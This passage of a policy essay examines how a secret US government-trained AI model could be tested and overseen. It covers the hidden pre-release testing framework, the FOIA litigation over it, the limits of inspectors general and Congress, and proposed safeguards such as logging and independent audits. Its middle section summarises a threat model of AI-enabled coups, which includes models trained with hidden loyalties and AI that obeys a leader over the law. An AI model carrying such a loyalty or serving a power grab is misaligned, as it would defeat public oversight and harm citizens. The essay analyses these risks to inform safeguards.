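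CAISI could test a government-trained model in the same way, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The experts would be well qualified, but the taskforce has included the Energy and Defense Departments, the two agencies most likely to build such a model, so some of them would be judging their colleagues' work.

The centre is also struggling. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November 2026 that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two unnamed former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings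 to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more prominence and money. The critics' worry seems stronger for a government model, because the White House would oversee both the builders and the testers.

An allied government could offer a second opinion, but the US government seems reluctant to allow that even for commercial models. Politico reported in September, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American tests were finished. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

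The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and restrictions on outside work mean they don't depend on AI companies for money. This addresses the conflict of interest in testing commercial models well, but it works less well for a government model because the agency that built the model might also fund the assessor. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research centres.

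Even independent testers can miss a lot. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure test results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford said evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. The developer of a public model learns from customers about failures its tests missed, but a secret model has far fewer users to report them.

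### The 2026 testing framework

The government already tests commercial models in secret, and how much outsiders learn about those tests suggests how much they would learn about tests of a secret model. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It asks companies to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before selected organisations, called trusted partners, get early access. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. Companies can decline, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

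The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies subject to the tests have seen more of the rules than the public has.

| Question | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| How long do agencies get a model before trusted partners do? | Up to 30 days |
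| Who decides which models qualify? | NSA, after consulting two other cyber offices |
| How capable must a model be to qualify? | Classified |
| Which companies take part? | Only what companies choose to reveal |
| What did the testers find? | Nobody has to publish it |
| What makes an organisation a trusted partner? | No published criteria |

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra. The NSA sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that no qualified outsider can catch the NSA's errors.

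The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and later sued four agencies for it. It argues that the government could use the framework to influence which models companies release and who gets them, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A White House spokesperson replied that just because materials are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

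On 30 October the government refused to release any records on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a blog post about the government's letter, reports that the 30 records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the government refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

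The government withheld the seven-page document under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The first exemption is hard to reconcile with Constantin's August report that the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The government may have classified part of the framework since then. There is no public sign that it has released the framework, although a court could still order it to.

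Democrats in Congress, too, were still pressing the White House for answers about the framework in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). If legislators struggle to get a seven-page document about testing companies' models, they may struggle more to get the test results for a secret government model.

Outsiders can test a commercial model themselves once it goes on sale, but they could not test a government-exclusive model. If the government also kept its own test results secret, outsiders would have no results to judge the model by.

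### Inspectors general and Congress

Each large US department has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can demand records and question staff. The Department of Energy's inspector general has already criticised the department's governance of AI. But the law lets the defence secretary stop an inspector general's work on intelligence or operational plans, provided that Congress is told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump removed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals she reviewed were unlawful, but did not reinstate anyone.

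Congress is more independent, and it controls the money. Federal law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and NNSA. But the committees have no laboratory for testing models, so they would rely on briefings from the agencies or on an assessor they trusted.

Overseers who have access may still not object. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the knowledge of the intelligence committees and the approval of a secret court. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, it was debated publicly and challenged in open court, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law cited for it did not authorise it.

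### When no vendor can refuse

A government that owns its model's weights doesn't have to accept a company's limits on their use, such as the two that Anthropic refused to drop.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, why removing such limits could be dangerous. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and those people can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would weaken that check. The paper describes three ways this might happen:

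- A leader could deploy AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law.
- Somebody could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then be present in every copy.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at tasks such as hacking and planning.

Of the three dangers, sole access seems the most relevant to a government-exclusive model, but it would give a small group an advantage only if the model was ahead of the others. The other two dangers don't require a lead. A model a year behind the companies' might still be good enough to run drones or screen officials' messages, and only cleared staff could check whom it obeyed. Government training reduces the risk that a company hides a loyalty in a model it sells to the army, but the government's own developers could hide one instead.

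The danger is greatest if the state absorbs the leading companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* leans against such a merger, largely because separate projects limit one another's power. Merging five companies into one heavily guarded site might make theft less likely, but it would also remove four potential counterweights. A modest government model alongside the companies would leave them all in place.

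Supporters of public AI such as Sitaraman and Pascal can answer that elected governments are more accountable than companies because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The US Constitution also restrains the state in ways it does not restrain private firms, which can rewrite their usage policies whenever they like. Companies have not reliably protected the public from government surveillance, either. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, and a Senate inquiry exposed the practice.

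This is a strong argument about who ought to set the limits, but voters can't punish a government for using a model in ways they never hear about. The law also has gaps that a vendor's policy may fill. US agencies can buy data about Americans, including phone location records, that they would normally need a warrant to demand from a phone company. In a report declassified in 2023, intelligence advisers acknowledged how revealing such data can be. Sifting it used to take many analysts, and a capable model would greatly reduce that labor. "All lawful uses" could well include this work. It would be better for Congress to forbid it than Anthropic, but until Congress does, a government that stops using vendors may be removing the only limit.

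### Conditions that would help

Davidson and his co-authors don't oppose all government AI. They want rules on legitimate use, audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and a guarantee that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. The table compares existing US law with the main safeguards that would suit a secret model.

| Safeguard | What it would require | Closest existing rule |
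|---|---|---|
| Logged use | A record of every request, kept by an office that doesn't use the model | A 2018 surveillance law required records of search terms about Americans, for one intelligence programme |
| Split authority | Different bodies to train the model, approve changes and use it | For nuclear weapons, the Energy Department builds them and the armed forces deploy them |
| Independent audit | Cleared testers who don't answer to the builders | Inspectors general have general audit powers, with the exceptions described above |
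| Several suppliers | No military function that depends on one model | Pentagon policy in 2026, but apparently not a legal duty |

None of the existing rules was written for AI models, and the table's first two are only precedents. Logging would be fairly easy to add. A laboratory with 60,000 conversations a day could have reviewers read a random 1 per cent, or 600 a day. If somebody misused the model in 50 conversations, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that reviewers would read at least one of them. With 200 conversations, the chance would be about 87 per cent. The logs would need guarding as closely as the weights, since a spy could learn from them what officials wanted to know.

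On paper, companies will soon face more formal checks than a government laboratory would. Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, agreeing to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord has no legal force and does not cover models that the government trains.

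Congress could write all four safeguards into the law that funds a government-trained model. It would have unusual leverage because the agency would need more funding for each new generation of the model. An agency that rents a commercial model, by contrast, can often pay for it from an ordinary software budget.
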